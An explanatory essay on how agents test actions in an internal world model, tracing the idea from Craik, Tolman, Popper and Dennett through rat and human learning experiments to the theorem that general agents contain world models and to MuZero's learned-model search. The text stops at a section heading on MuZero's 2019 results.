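# Testing hypotheses in an internal world model: from Popperian creatures to AI agents

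## Trying actions out in the head: Craik, Tolman, Popper and Dennett

An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of some result, such as a person, a rat, a robot or a computer program. It can find out whether an action works by performing it. Some agents can also predict the outcome first and drop the action if the prediction looks bad. To do this, they need a *world model*, the part of an agent that predicts what would follow from an action. They use it to run an *internal trial*, in which the agent generates a candidate action, predicts its consequences, evaluates the prediction, and bases its choice on the evaluation. Psychologists and philosophers described internal trials in people and animals long before engineers built learning programs around them. For example, MuZero looks ahead in games with a model it has learned, and Dreamer practises on experience that its own model generates.

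Suppose someone wants a book from a high shelf, looks at the swivel chair by the desk, pictures it rolling away underfoot, and fetches the stepladder instead. They need never have fallen off a swivel chair, because general knowledge about castors and weight is enough to rule out standing on one. Another person might fetch the stepladder from habit, without thinking about the chair. An onlooker would see the same behaviour in both cases, which is one reason psychologists argued for so long about whether animals try out actions in their heads.

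### A model that works the way the thing works

The British psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its classic statement. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, the only book he published before his death in 1945, started from the power of thought to predict events. Engineers do not put up bridges haphazardly and wait to see which ones collapse. They work out the strength beforehand, and Craik broke the process into three steps:

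1. Translation: the engineer turns the external process into words, numbers or other symbols.
2. Inference: reasoning leads from these symbols to other symbols.
3. Retranslation: the engineer turns the new symbols back into external processes, by building the bridge to the design, or at least recognises that events match the prediction.

The procedure ends roughly where a physical experiment would have ended, although there is no bridge inside the engineer's head.

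Craik pointed out that machines of his day already did this. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like a tide, but it combined oscillations of several frequencies into one that followed the water level at a given place from moment to moment. Drawing on such cases, Craik defined a model as a physical or chemical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way as that process in the aspects under consideration. It does not have to look like the process.

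Craik argued that we use models because they are cheap, fast and convenient. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank, and nobody would test plans for a toy boat on a full-size liner. Craik proposed that the nervous system likewise lets its owner try out actions on a model. In his account, the sense organs translate outside events into neural patterns, these patterns excite others, and the result drives the muscles.

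Brains have an advantage over models that use tanks and pulleys, because a nervous system has to produce only combinations of excited elements, never a stable physical object. Craik gave the example of a person who piles up bricks to find out whether the whole numbers go on for ever. The pile topples or the bricks run out, but a calculating machine with enough dials does not have this problem. The same freedom lets a neural model represent things that could not physically happen. Craik acknowledged that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, since it will have some property that the original lacks or lack one that the original has. An agent that relies on its model at that point will choose badly without realizing it.

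Later writers most often quote a passage at the end of the chapter, where Craik says that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to future situations before they arise. The model must include the organism's own actions because, to help it choose, the model has to predict what happens *if* it does one thing rather than another. Kelvin's machine only had to forecast the tide, which didn't depend on what anyone did. Craik thought animals had a more limited form of this ability. An animal that can represent danger before it comes avoids it, and is spared what he called "repeated bitter experience".

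Craik offered this as a hypothesis, and the abstract of *The Nature of Explanation* ends with the hope that experiments will settle the question. He admitted that his physiological evidence was scanty. Anatomists and electrophysiologists had found nerve pathways whose excitation parallels the stimulus that caused it. This supports the translation step, but it leaves open whether any process in the brain then predicts events before they happen.

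### What the rats had learned

Better evidence came from experiments with rats in mazes. Psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century agreed that with practice a rat makes fewer wrong turns and reaches food faster, but they disagreed sharply about what had changed inside the rat.

The dominant school held a stimulus-response theory. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* summarises it as the view that learning strengthens a connection between the representation of a stimulus and the mechanism that produces a response, much as a telephone switchboard connects an incoming line to an outgoing one. Craik complained of theorists who compared the nervous system to a telephone exchange and explained no further. On the stimulus-response theory, a rat turns left at the third junction because left turns there have led to food, and it need not know where the food is.

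It was a serious scientific programme. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how Clark Hull, its leading theorist, rejected introspection entirely, chose very simple set-ups such as a T-shaped maze, and tied every theoretical quantity to something observable. Hull hoped to use these quantities, which included habit strength (the bond between stimulus and response), drive and incentive, to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial.

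Edward Tolman, an American psychologist, was the most energetic opponent of the stimulus-response view. *Place vs. Response Learning* quotes a former student who remembered Tolman saying in a lecture that the theory needed an O, for "organism", between its S and its R, and that the R should really be a B, for "behavior". He then called it the SOB theory. Tolman's break with behaviourism seems to have been less sudden than in the usual story, which *Re-charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* relates. In that story, he announced the break in 1948, in the paper "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", after experiments that behaviourist theories could not explain. But his book against the stimulus-response view came out in 1932, and one of the most telling experiments is even older.

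Tolman and his colleague Charles Honzik ran that experiment in 1930 with three groups of rats in the same maze. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook presentation of their data, gives the pattern:

| Group | Food at the end of the maze | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From day 1 | Fell steadily from day to day |
| 2 | Never | Stayed high |
| 3 | From day 11 only | Dropped sharply on day 12 and stayed down |

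The third group improved almost at once when food appeared on day 11. If food were needed to strengthen the right connections, these rats would have strengthened none in ten days of wandering, and would then have improved as slowly as the first group had. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout while they wandered but had no reason to use it until there was food. He called this latent learning.

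A defender of the older theory could reply that unrewarded rats slowly form the right habits anyway, since leaving the maze may itself be a mild reward, and that food then gives them the incentive to perform those habits. Hull's scheme allowed for this because it kept habit strength separate from incentive. But food was supposed to explain learning, and in this version it mostly explains performance, which is close to what Tolman had been saying.

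The detour experiment is harder to explain by rewarded movements alone. Rats first learned a single roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) describes what each theory predicted. Rats that had learned only which movements were rewarded should take the path most like the old one, path 9 or 10. Rats with something like a map would know that the food lay ahead and to the right, and should take a path that pointed there, such as path 6. The rats chose path 6. They had never been rewarded for taking it, so a strengthened response can't explain the choice, and neither can the obvious extension of the old habit to a similar path.

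The rats may still have been steering by some landmark near the food, and a single experiment of this design cannot rule that out in every case. Even if Tolman was right about the map, which is a world model or a good part of one, having a map is different from running internal trials on it. A rat might have considered several paths, predicted where each would lead, and rejected all but one. Or it might have had a sense of where the food was and simply headed that way. Either way, it would have ended up on path 6. The experiments make a good case that the rats had stored knowledge of the layout that reward had not produced, and that they could use it in a new way. But the experiments leave largely open whether the rats compared alternatives in the way Craik had in mind. Tolman nevertheless closed the 1948 paper by extending cognitive maps to human affairs, in an argument he labelled "cavalier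 and dogmatic".

### Errors that kill the agent

Karl Popper came to the subject from the philosophy of science. He held that scientists cannot prove their theories but make progress by trying to refute them. His best-known phrase for the benefit of this is that we can let our theories "die in our stead" (as quoted in Godfrey-Smith, *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, 2018). It comes from "Natural Selection and the Emergence of the Mind", a lecture he gave at Cambridge on 8 November 1977, which was the first Darwin Lecture according to *Popper and Darwinism* (2010).

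Popper had already expressed this thought in *Science as Falsification*, the text of a 1953 lecture, where he wrote that theories and conjectures "suffer in our stead" in the struggle for survival. There he compared Einstein with an amoeba. Both proceed by trial and error, but Einstein looks for his mistakes, using arguments and the hardest experiments he can devise, while the amoeba is stuck with whatever it is trying. Popper observed that a dogmatic creature does eventually get rid of its bad hypotheses, but only because it dies with them.

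Popper was writing about theories, whose decisive test is an observation or experiment outside the head. The person who rejects the swivel chair tests an *action*, and does so in the head, against beliefs about chairs that they hold fixed. Popper's scheme has a similar inner step, since he thought deductive reasoning was indispensable for discovering a theory's implications, including its weak spots. The outer test is still necessary, because an agent that only checks its actions against its model will never learn that the model is wrong.

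Popper also did not believe that a learner could start without any assumptions. He imagined a machine that learns the laws of a toy world, such as a sequence of coloured counters, from repetition alone. He argued that its builders must first have decided what makes up that world, which things in it count as similar, and what sort of laws the machine is to find. Animals are likewise born with expectations, which can be wrong. A baby "expects" to be fed, for example, but may be abandoned.

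The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew on Popper's phrase to name a kind of animal. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) arranged creatures by how they generate and test new behaviour. A *Skinnerian creature*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries out one action after another in the world until something works, and built-in reinforcers make it repeat what worked. This is learning, which, as Godfrey-Smith stresses, requires the experience to change how the animal behaves the next time; pulling back from a shock is not enough. A rat may first press a lever at random, then press it again because food followed.

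Skinnerian learning is a fine capacity, in Dennett's words, "so long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". A *Popperian creature* selects among its possible actions and rejects the truly stupid ones before it risks anything. Dennett jokes that Popperian creatures survive because they are smart, whereas Skinnerian creatures survive by luck, though it was also luck that made the Popperian ones smart. Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett sometimes applies the "Popperian" label too readily.

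Dennett proposed that an "inner environment" weeds out bad actions by favouring, more often than not, the ones the real world would also have rewarded. To do that, it must hold a lot of information about the outside world. He warned against picturing it as a replica, because a perfect copy would include a little stove in your head hot enough to burn the little finger you put on it. The information has to be there in some usable form, and its origin has to be explained without miracles. Some of it may come from evolution and some from the creature's own past mishaps, so a Popperian creature does not avoid real errors altogether, but it gets more use out of each one.

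Dennett also quoted the computer scientist John Holland, who said such a model lets a system look ahead and avoid acts that would commit it irretrievably to disaster, such as stepping off a cliff. It also lets the system make what Holland called stage-setting moves, which gain nothing now but bring benefits later. Trial and error in the world does poorly at both, because nobody survives a fatal step to learn from it and a stage-setting move earns no reward at the time.

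Clever-looking behaviour is poor evidence that an animal is trying actions out in its head. Beavers build dams that take months to finish, so an observer could easily credit them with a plan. In Dennett's favourite experiment, the ethologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. This suggests that they were simply responding to the sound. Watching beavers on an ordinary riverbank had never shown this, because there the sound of running water and a leak in the dam go together. Dennett recommended the general method of putting an abnormal obstacle or opportunity in a creature's way and watching what it does.

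### The same idea in a machine

Researchers who build artificial agents have their own terms for these ideas, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. A single example can illustrate them all. A wheeled robot has to bring a parcel to a workbench, and a ledge with a half-metre drop lies in between. The robot can drive straight off the ledge, which takes one step, or go round by a ramp, which takes six.

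*Reward* is the number that the designers assign to each event. Suppose the robot gets 10 for delivering the parcel, −100 for breaking and −1 for each step. *Value* is the total future reward expected from a situation. If the robot is at the ledge and will take the ramp, which takes six steps, the value is 10 − 6 = 4. If it will drive off the ledge instead, which takes one step, and breaks with probability *p*, the value is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* − 1, or 9 − 110*p*.

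A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a situation to an action. The robot's policy might turn it towards the ramp whenever its camera shows an edge. If the robot turns without predicting anything at that moment, the turn is a *reflex*. This is true whether it acquired the policy by breaking down a dozen times, like a Skinnerian creature, or by falling only in a simulation.

The world model would supply *p*. Given the robot's present situation and the action "drive forward", it might predict a cracked axle three times in ten. Driving off then comes out at −24 and the ramp at 4, so the robot takes the ramp. This is an internal trial, and its result depends on how accurate the predicted risk is. Had the model put the risk at one in a hundred, driving off would have come out at 7.9 and the robot would have gone over the edge. The choice flips at a risk of about 4.5 per cent,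 so a modest error in the model can wreck the robot even if it calculates correctly.

With more than two options the robot needs a *search*, an orderly way of running the model over many sequences of actions and comparing the results. Five possible moves at each of six steps already make 15,625 sequences, so practical programs use a policy to choose which moves to examine first and an estimate of value to judge a position without following it to the end.

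The last two terms come from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out its working at length before its answer, and that working is called the *chain of thought*. If one controls the robot, it may write that the drop is half a metre, that a fall could crack the axle, and that the ramp is slower but safe, and then command the robot to take the ramp. This text contains every part of an internal trial, but it is one only if the command depends on the prediction. The network could write the same sentences after already settling on the ramp.

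## What counts as an internal trial

Neither clever behaviour nor a plausible chain of thought is enough to establish an internal trial. A stricter test comes from splitting the definition into four conditions:

1. Generation: the agent comes up with at least one candidate action without performing it.
2. Prediction: it works out what would follow from the candidate.
3. Evaluation: it rates the predicted result as good or bad.
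4. Dependence: what it then does depends on that rating, so that a sufficiently different prediction would have led to a different choice.

One candidate is enough, because an agent that rejects its only idea and stays put has still made a choice. Any of the conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, someone who has already signed for a new car may imagine the drive home and enjoy the thought, but imagining it did not affect their decision to buy the car. Dependence is the hardest condition to establish, because it concerns what the agent would have done if the prediction had been different, and an observer sees only what the agent did.

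### Filtering is not yet testing

Philosophers disagree about whether the prediction is needed. Dennett sometimes sets a low bar for Popperian creatures, one that fish easily meet. In those discussions, a creature qualifies as long as it does not try out new behaviour blindly and uses information from its surroundings to filter what it tries.

Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning would then be enough. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event tends to come before another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food, and begins to respond to the first as it already did to the second. An animal that has learned that a certain shadow precedes a predator, for example, may freeze when it sees the shadow. Outside information has shaped its behavior, but it need not have considered running and foreseen being caught.

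Associative learning can require very few neurons. If neuron A already makes neuron C fire, and neuron B tends to be active at the same time, the link from B to C strengthens until B can make C fire alone. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn by classical conditioning. If the label "Popperian" covers the worm, it no longer distinguishes creatures that can reject a bad option without acting on it. Godfrey-Smith therefore requires an internal "consequence-assessor", so that the animal generates options in one phase and tests them in a separate phase, both internally.

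This is a demanding standard, and Godfrey-Smith suspects that meeting it may take causal reasoning. When wind shakes a branch and fruit falls, many animals could learn to expect fruit after wind, but realising that they could shake the branch themselves takes something more. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested New Caledonian crows on a similar problem with a puzzle box. The crows repeated actions that had brought them food but did not solve this problem, while two-year-old children did. Godfrey-Smith counts people as Popperian creatures. He thinks some other mammals and birds might be too, but that it is not completely clear that any other animal is.

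In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to Hayley Clatterbuck's essay on his work, Dennett (2018) admitted that he had skimped on how evolution could turn Skinnerian creatures into Popperian ones. He sketched intermediate creatures that rank their options by the immediate feeling each one arouses, as though it had a good or bad "smell". His extreme case is the Garcia effect, in which a rat that falls ill once after eating a food avoids it from then on. Dennett asked whether such a rat is Popperian, since it seems to have a model of the world that it can update quickly. He answered that the rat's design has a Popperian rationale, but that the rat is easy to trick because it has "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model".

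The rat's refusal to eat need meet only three of the four conditions. The rat has a candidate action, eating the food in front of it. It rates the action, and its choice depends on the rating. But it need not predict anything, because the smell itself has become repellent. It would refuse the food even if something else had made it ill and the food was harmless. Dennett thinks people do this too, for example when they shy away from a hypothesis without examining it because it "smacks of teleology".

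Dennett is probably right that evolution passed through many such stages. The definition should still be strict, so that an investigator can use it to identify what each intermediate case lacks, which here is the prediction.

### Before the choice or long before it

The conditions don't specify when the trial must take place. The robot at the ledge could run its trial at the moment of choice, which is *decision-time planning*. It could also have spent the previous night driving off ten thousand ledges in its world model, while a learning algorithm adjusted its policy after each fall. This is *imagination training*, and it can let the robot turn away from a real ledge without running a new trial.

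Popper's phrase fits both robots, because neither has broken an axle. But imagination training rejects hypotheses overnight, and by morning the robot may be acting on reflex. This matters when something changes. If somebody has put a thick mattress below the ledge, a robot that plans on the spot can include the mattress in its prediction and save five steps by going off the ledge. The trained robot takes the ramp unless its training included mattresses. An agent can also do both, using a trained policy to suggest options that it then tests.

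Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, suggested that the brain might use the same arrangement, with a world model supplying the signals that train a habit. The habit would store the results of planning, so the brain could act on them later without planning again. They pointed to Dyna, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a habit-like learner on experience simulated by a world model.

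Researchers in the field distinguish between *model-free* and *model-based* learning. Model-free learning strengthens actions that have been rewarded, much as in a Skinnerian creature. Model-based learning builds up knowledge of what leads to what and uses it to evaluate actions. The behavioural tests below aim to tell the two apart, which is not quite the same as detecting internal trials, though it is close.

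### Spoiling the reward

The traditional test is outcome devaluation, which Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe as the gold standard. It goes as follows:

1. A rat learns to press two levers. The left one delivers pellets of one flavour and the right one pellets of another.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenters spoil one flavour, for instance by giving it to the rat and then making the rat ill.
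3. The rat returns to the levers, which now deliver nothing.

If the rat knows which lever produces which flavour, it should favour the lever whose pellets it still likes. A rat with only a habit should press both as before, because pressing either lever has always produced food and has never been followed by illness. The levers deliver nothing in the last step so that the rat can't learn during the test that one of them now produces something nasty. The experiment uses two levers because illness and missing rewards might make a rat less keen to press anything, but that would reduce pressing on both rather than create a preference for one.

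Rats typically pass this test early in training. After extensive practice, under some conditions, they may stop distinguishing between the levers. Pressing a lever can therefore start as a choice based on its outcome and become a habit, without any visible change in the rat's ordinary behaviour.

A rat that passes the devaluation test has used knowledge of a specific outcome, which Tolman's mazes could not establish for any single choice. But the rat might have used that knowledge before the test. If it mentally rehearsed pressing the levers while recovering in its cage, and came to value one of them less, it could later press the other by reflex. Devaluation therefore separates knowledge of outcomes from habit much better than it separates decision-time planning from imagination training.

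### The two-step task

Devaluation gives the experimenter one informative moment per animal. Daw and colleagues wanted information from every trial, so they gave 17 people a gambling game with two choices in each round. The first choice, between two Tibetan characters (A and B), led to one of two coloured screens, say pink and blue. A led to pink 70 per cent of the time and to blue 30 per cent, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered a further choice between two options, which paid out money with probabilities that drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so players had to keep learning.

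Rounds in which something unusual happens reveal how a player learns. Suppose a player picks A, lands on blue by the rare route, and wins. Someone who learns only by reinforcement will tend to pick A again, because A was followed by money. A player who uses a model of the game will reason that blue now looks promising and that B usually leads there, so the win should make this player less likely to repeat A.

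Some simple numbers make the reversal visible. Let both screens start with a value of 0.5 (an even chance of winning), ignore the choice between options on each screen, and let the win raise blue to 0.6. The model-based player weights each screen by the chance of reaching it:

- A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53.
- B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

B comes out ahead, although the player has just won with A. The model-free player raises the value of A itself to 0.6, leaves B at 0.5, and stays. The same arithmetic gives the tendencies in all four cases:

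| Route after the first choice | Result | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Win | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
| Common | No win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare | Win | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Rare | No win | Switches | Repeats the choice |

Over 201 rounds each, the players used both strategies. Winning made them more likely to repeat the first choice overall, as expected from reinforcement, but the effect also depended on whether the route had been common or rare. The effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 people, the dependence on the route was clear in 10, and seven people showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based.

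In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both model-free and model-based evaluation, in proportions that matched each person's choices. This finding led Daw and colleagues to propose that a world model may help to train habits. If it does, even a model-based pattern of choices doesn't show how much a person planned at the moment of choice.

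### Habits that pass for plans

Akam and colleagues simulated players and found a more direct problem. Planning hardly helps in the original game because so much depends on chance. Their simulated planner won 55.7 per cent of rounds and a simple model-free learner won 55.8 per cent. People who know how the game works plan anyway, but animals are less willing to make an effort that brings no benefit, so researchers who wanted to use the task with animals had reason to make planning more useful. Akam and colleagues also studied a simplified version, in which the common route came up 80 per cent of the time. One screen gave a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and the two swapped every 50 rounds. In this version the planner won 64.9 per cent of rounds and the model-free learner won 59.4 per cent.

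Unfortunately, a certain kind of habit also works in the cleaner game. One artificial player, which Akam and colleagues called "reward-as-cue", treated the last result as a signal for what to do next. After a win on pink or a loss on blue it chose A, and after a win on blue or a loss on pink it chose B. These choices exactly match the model-based player's in the table, including after rare routes. Yet the reward-as-cue player never predicts where A or B will lead. It has four fixed responses, which it could learn by reinforcement alone.

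Longer stretches of play distinguish this player from a planner, because only the most recent round affects it, whereas a planner's estimates also reflect earlier rounds. A more sophisticated "latent-state" player is harder to distinguish. It keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently the good one and has a fixed response for each case. It won about as often as the planner and made very similar choices. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting rival strategies to the data, but they had simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds, and real experiments are usually far shorter.

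The latent-state player has something like a world model, since it infers a fact about the game that it can't see. But it doesn't predict what would follow from a candidate action. It already has a response to "pink is good" and never has to work out why A is the right one.

The objection is weaker against the experiment by Daw and colleagues, because their players had learned the game's structure beforehand and about 200 rounds gave them little opportunity to discover such shortcuts. It matters more for heavily trained animals, and perhaps for heavily trained people. A demanding second task normally interferes with model-based choices in this game, but after long practice it stops doing so. Akam and colleagues suggest that the practiced players may have replaced planning with a latent-state habit.

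As remedies, they proposed training subjects less, recording from the brain, or changing the routes during the game. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task that changes the routes. The common and rare routes swap from time to time, so that A now usually leads to blue. The rule "won on pink, so choose A" then leads to the wrong choice, while a planner only has to update its model. Simple fixed responses therefore stop working, though a habit with enough internal states could in principle still handle the swaps.

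### Rats at a choice point

Researchers have long used brain recordings in rats to address this problem. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* notes that researchers had studied deliberation and routine extensively in rodents, but had tested the model-based/model-free distinction mostly in people.

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and moves its head back and forth between the two arms. Psychologists call this *vicarious trial and error*, a name based on the assumption that the rat is mentally trying out each arm. The best evidence that it might be comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each usually fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Researchers can work out where the rat is by recording many of these cells at once.

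*The hippocampus and exploration* describes recordings Adam Johnson and David Redish made from rats at a choice point in a maze, where a mistake had serious consequences. Place cells fired even though the rat was not in the locations they represent. Their firing formed a coordinated pattern that swept forward into the arms ahead while the rat stood still.

This comes closer to prediction than anything in the rats' outward behaviour. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, add that the sweeps arise early in learning and disappear shortly afterwards, which fits a change from deliberation to habit. The pausing follows a similar course. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that healthy rats paused more before they had located the reward than on later trials.

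Evaluation and dependence are harder to show. A sweep down the left arm might help the rat decide, or it might accompany a decision that other parts of the brain are making. Bett and colleagues also damaged the hippocampus in some of their rats, and these rats chose less accurately in a maze where the reward changed places. The hippocampus therefore contributes to good choices, but damaging it can impair a rat's memory of the maze as well as any sweeps through it, so the experiment doesn't show which impairment made the choices worse. A test of dependence would alter a single sweep and check whether the rat turns the other way.

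### A theorem about capable agents

Artificial agents can also be studied mathematically. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense that an observer can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out fatal mistakes. The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far, and it always chooses the same action for the same input. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the ledge and then the workbench, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's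 *depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Finally, the agent must be competent. On every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent, where *δ* is called the failure rate. Then, if *P* is the true probability that an action in some state leads to some other state, the observer's estimate of *P* is wrong by at most

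√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. The robot at the ledge can serve as an example if a mechanic can always repair it and the true risk of a cracked axle is 0.3 per drive. The observer gives it the goal of driving off the ledge ten times and cracking the axle either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first move commits it to one side of the bet. When *r* is 2, "more than two" is the better side, with a probability of 0.62, but when *r* is 3, "at most three" is better, with a probability of 0.65. A perfect agent therefore changes sides between 2 and 3, and from this change the observer can infer a risk of about 0.3. With similar bets for every state and action, the observer obtains a full model without inspecting the robot's internals.

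Greater depth makes the estimate more accurate. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error in this example is at most about 0.10 at a depth of 50 and about 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Estimates for rare events are much less certain in relative terms. If the true risk is 3 per cent, the error at depth 50 could still be as large as 3.6 percentage points, which is more than the risk. Richens and colleagues note that a competent agent may never have had to learn about some improbable transitions, and a serious accident could well be one of them.

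They also proved that the result fails for agents that only pursue goals they can reach in the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed, so we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices.

The theorem's assumptions seem stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance was high. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that randomises must still learn how its world works, though the model reconstructed from it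 is less accurate.

None of this shows that the agent runs trials in its model. In principle, a planner could work out the best action for every history and every goal up to some depth, write the answers into an enormous table, and then be switched off. A machine that looks up its actions in the table would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract the same model from its bets. But every action it takes would be a reflex. The table is an extreme product of imagination training, with all the predicting done beforehand. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they proved the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

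Part of the difficulty is that "model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers apply "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can be viewed as containing an implicit model. The theorem concerns a model in this implicit sense, but an internal trial requires some part of the agent to produce a prediction before the agent chooses. In a neural network, researchers can look for that prediction in the internal activity, change it, and see whether the network then acts differently.

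## How MuZero searches with a learned model

MuZero is easier to study than most neural networks because it makes its predictions in a separate step, which anyone running the program can read or alter. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the program, which DeepMind built as the successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Both programs look ahead before they move. AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules, so it could work out exactly which position a move would lead to, but MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules from experience.

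### Three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks that work together:

1. The *representation* function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of a video game, into a *hidden state*, which is a block of numbers.
2. The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
3. The *prediction* function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a *policy prior*, the network's initial preference among the actions, expressed as probabilities.

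The representation function runs once, at the start of a search. The program can then follow a sequence of actions without playing them in the real game, by repeatedly feeding the dynamics function its own output. This sequence of predicted steps is called a *rollout*.

Like Kelvin's tide predictor, MuZero's hidden state need not look like what it represents, and training doesn't require that the board be recoverable from it. The search also isn't given the game's rules. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the real position, so deeper in the search it could consider illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. In practice, the network soon stops proposing moves that never occur in real games.

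### One cycle of the search

MuZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. The tree starts from the present situation, the root. Each branch is an action, and each node is the hidden state that the action is predicted to lead to. The program builds the tree one node at a time, in cycles called simulations:

1. Select: starting at the root, it follows the highest-scoring action at each node until it comes to an action it has not tried there.
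2. Expand: the dynamics function predicts the reward and the next hidden state for that action, and the program adds the new node to the tree.
3. Evaluate: the prediction function estimates the new node's value and supplies a policy prior for the actions beyond it.
4. Back up: the program combines the predicted rewards along the path with the value at its end, averages the total into the record of every action on the path, and adds one to each action's visit count.

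The score used for selection is

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average value found for action *a*, *P*(*a*) is its prior probability, *n*(*a*) is its number of visits, and *N* is the number of visits to all actions at that node. The multiplier *c* is 1.25 + log((*N* + 19,653)/19,652), which is only 1.29 after 800 visits. The search can therefore choose an action because its average value is high, or because its prior probability is high and it has had few visits. An action's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows slowly while the search visits other actions.

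The robot at the ledge is again the example, with values on a scale from 0 to 1 and no rewards along the way. Its policy prior gives 50 per cent to driving off, 40 per cent to the ramp and 10 per cent to waiting. Untried actions start with a *Q* of zero. All the scores are zero in the first simulation, and in this example the tie goes to the action with the highest prior.

| Simulation | Score: drive off | Score: ramp | Score: wait | Action followed | Value found |
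|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drive off | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.13 | Drive off | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.18 | Ramp | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.22 | Ramp | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.25 | Ramp | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.28 | Ramp | 0.9 |

At first, driving off looks good because it puts the robot close to the workbench. The second simulation goes one step further and returns a value of zero, which lowers the average for driving off to 0.3. A human might explain the zero by a cracked axle, but MuZero uses only the number. The ramp's bonus then puts the ramp ahead, and the good values found there keep it ahead. The search ends with four visits to the ramp and two to driving off.

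MuZero uses these visit counts to choose its real action. During training, it picks an action *a* at random with probability proportional to *n*(*a*)^(1/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that falls as training goes on. The robot takes the ramp 67 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 94 per cent of the time at 0.25. When the aim is only to play well, the agent takes the most visited action, as *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains.

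The search never tried waiting, so its six simulations could not have shown whether waiting was the best option. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root so that the search sometimes tries actions it would otherwise skip.

### Learning from the search

After acting, MuZero stores what happened. It later takes a stretch of stored experience, runs its model forward for five steps using the actions it really took, and adjusts all three functions together so that their outputs move closer to three targets:

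- For rewards, the target is the reward the agent actually received.
- For values in board games, it is the final result. In Atari video games, it is the next ten real rewards, discounted slightly for delay, plus the search's own estimate of the value from there on. Using an estimate to improve an estimate like this is called *bootstrapping*.
- For the policy, it is the share of visits that the search gave to each action.

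The robot's policy target is 33 per cent for driving off, 67 per cent for the ramp and zero for waiting, compared with a prior of 50, 40 and 10. Training pushes the policy network towards the new figures, so it learns to reproduce the search's result without searching. The next search at a similar ledge then starts out favouring the ramp and can use its simulations to explore what comes after it.

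This only works if the search sometimes gives a different result from the network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that low-compute searches that mostly repeat the network's first preference can produce many positions but little new information about which moves are good.

The rewards and final results still come from the real environment, so MuZero still needs the "repeated bitter experience" that Craik thought a model would spare an animal. Its main Atari version learned from 20 billion frames of play, and a robot trained this way would be damaged many times.

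### The results in 2019

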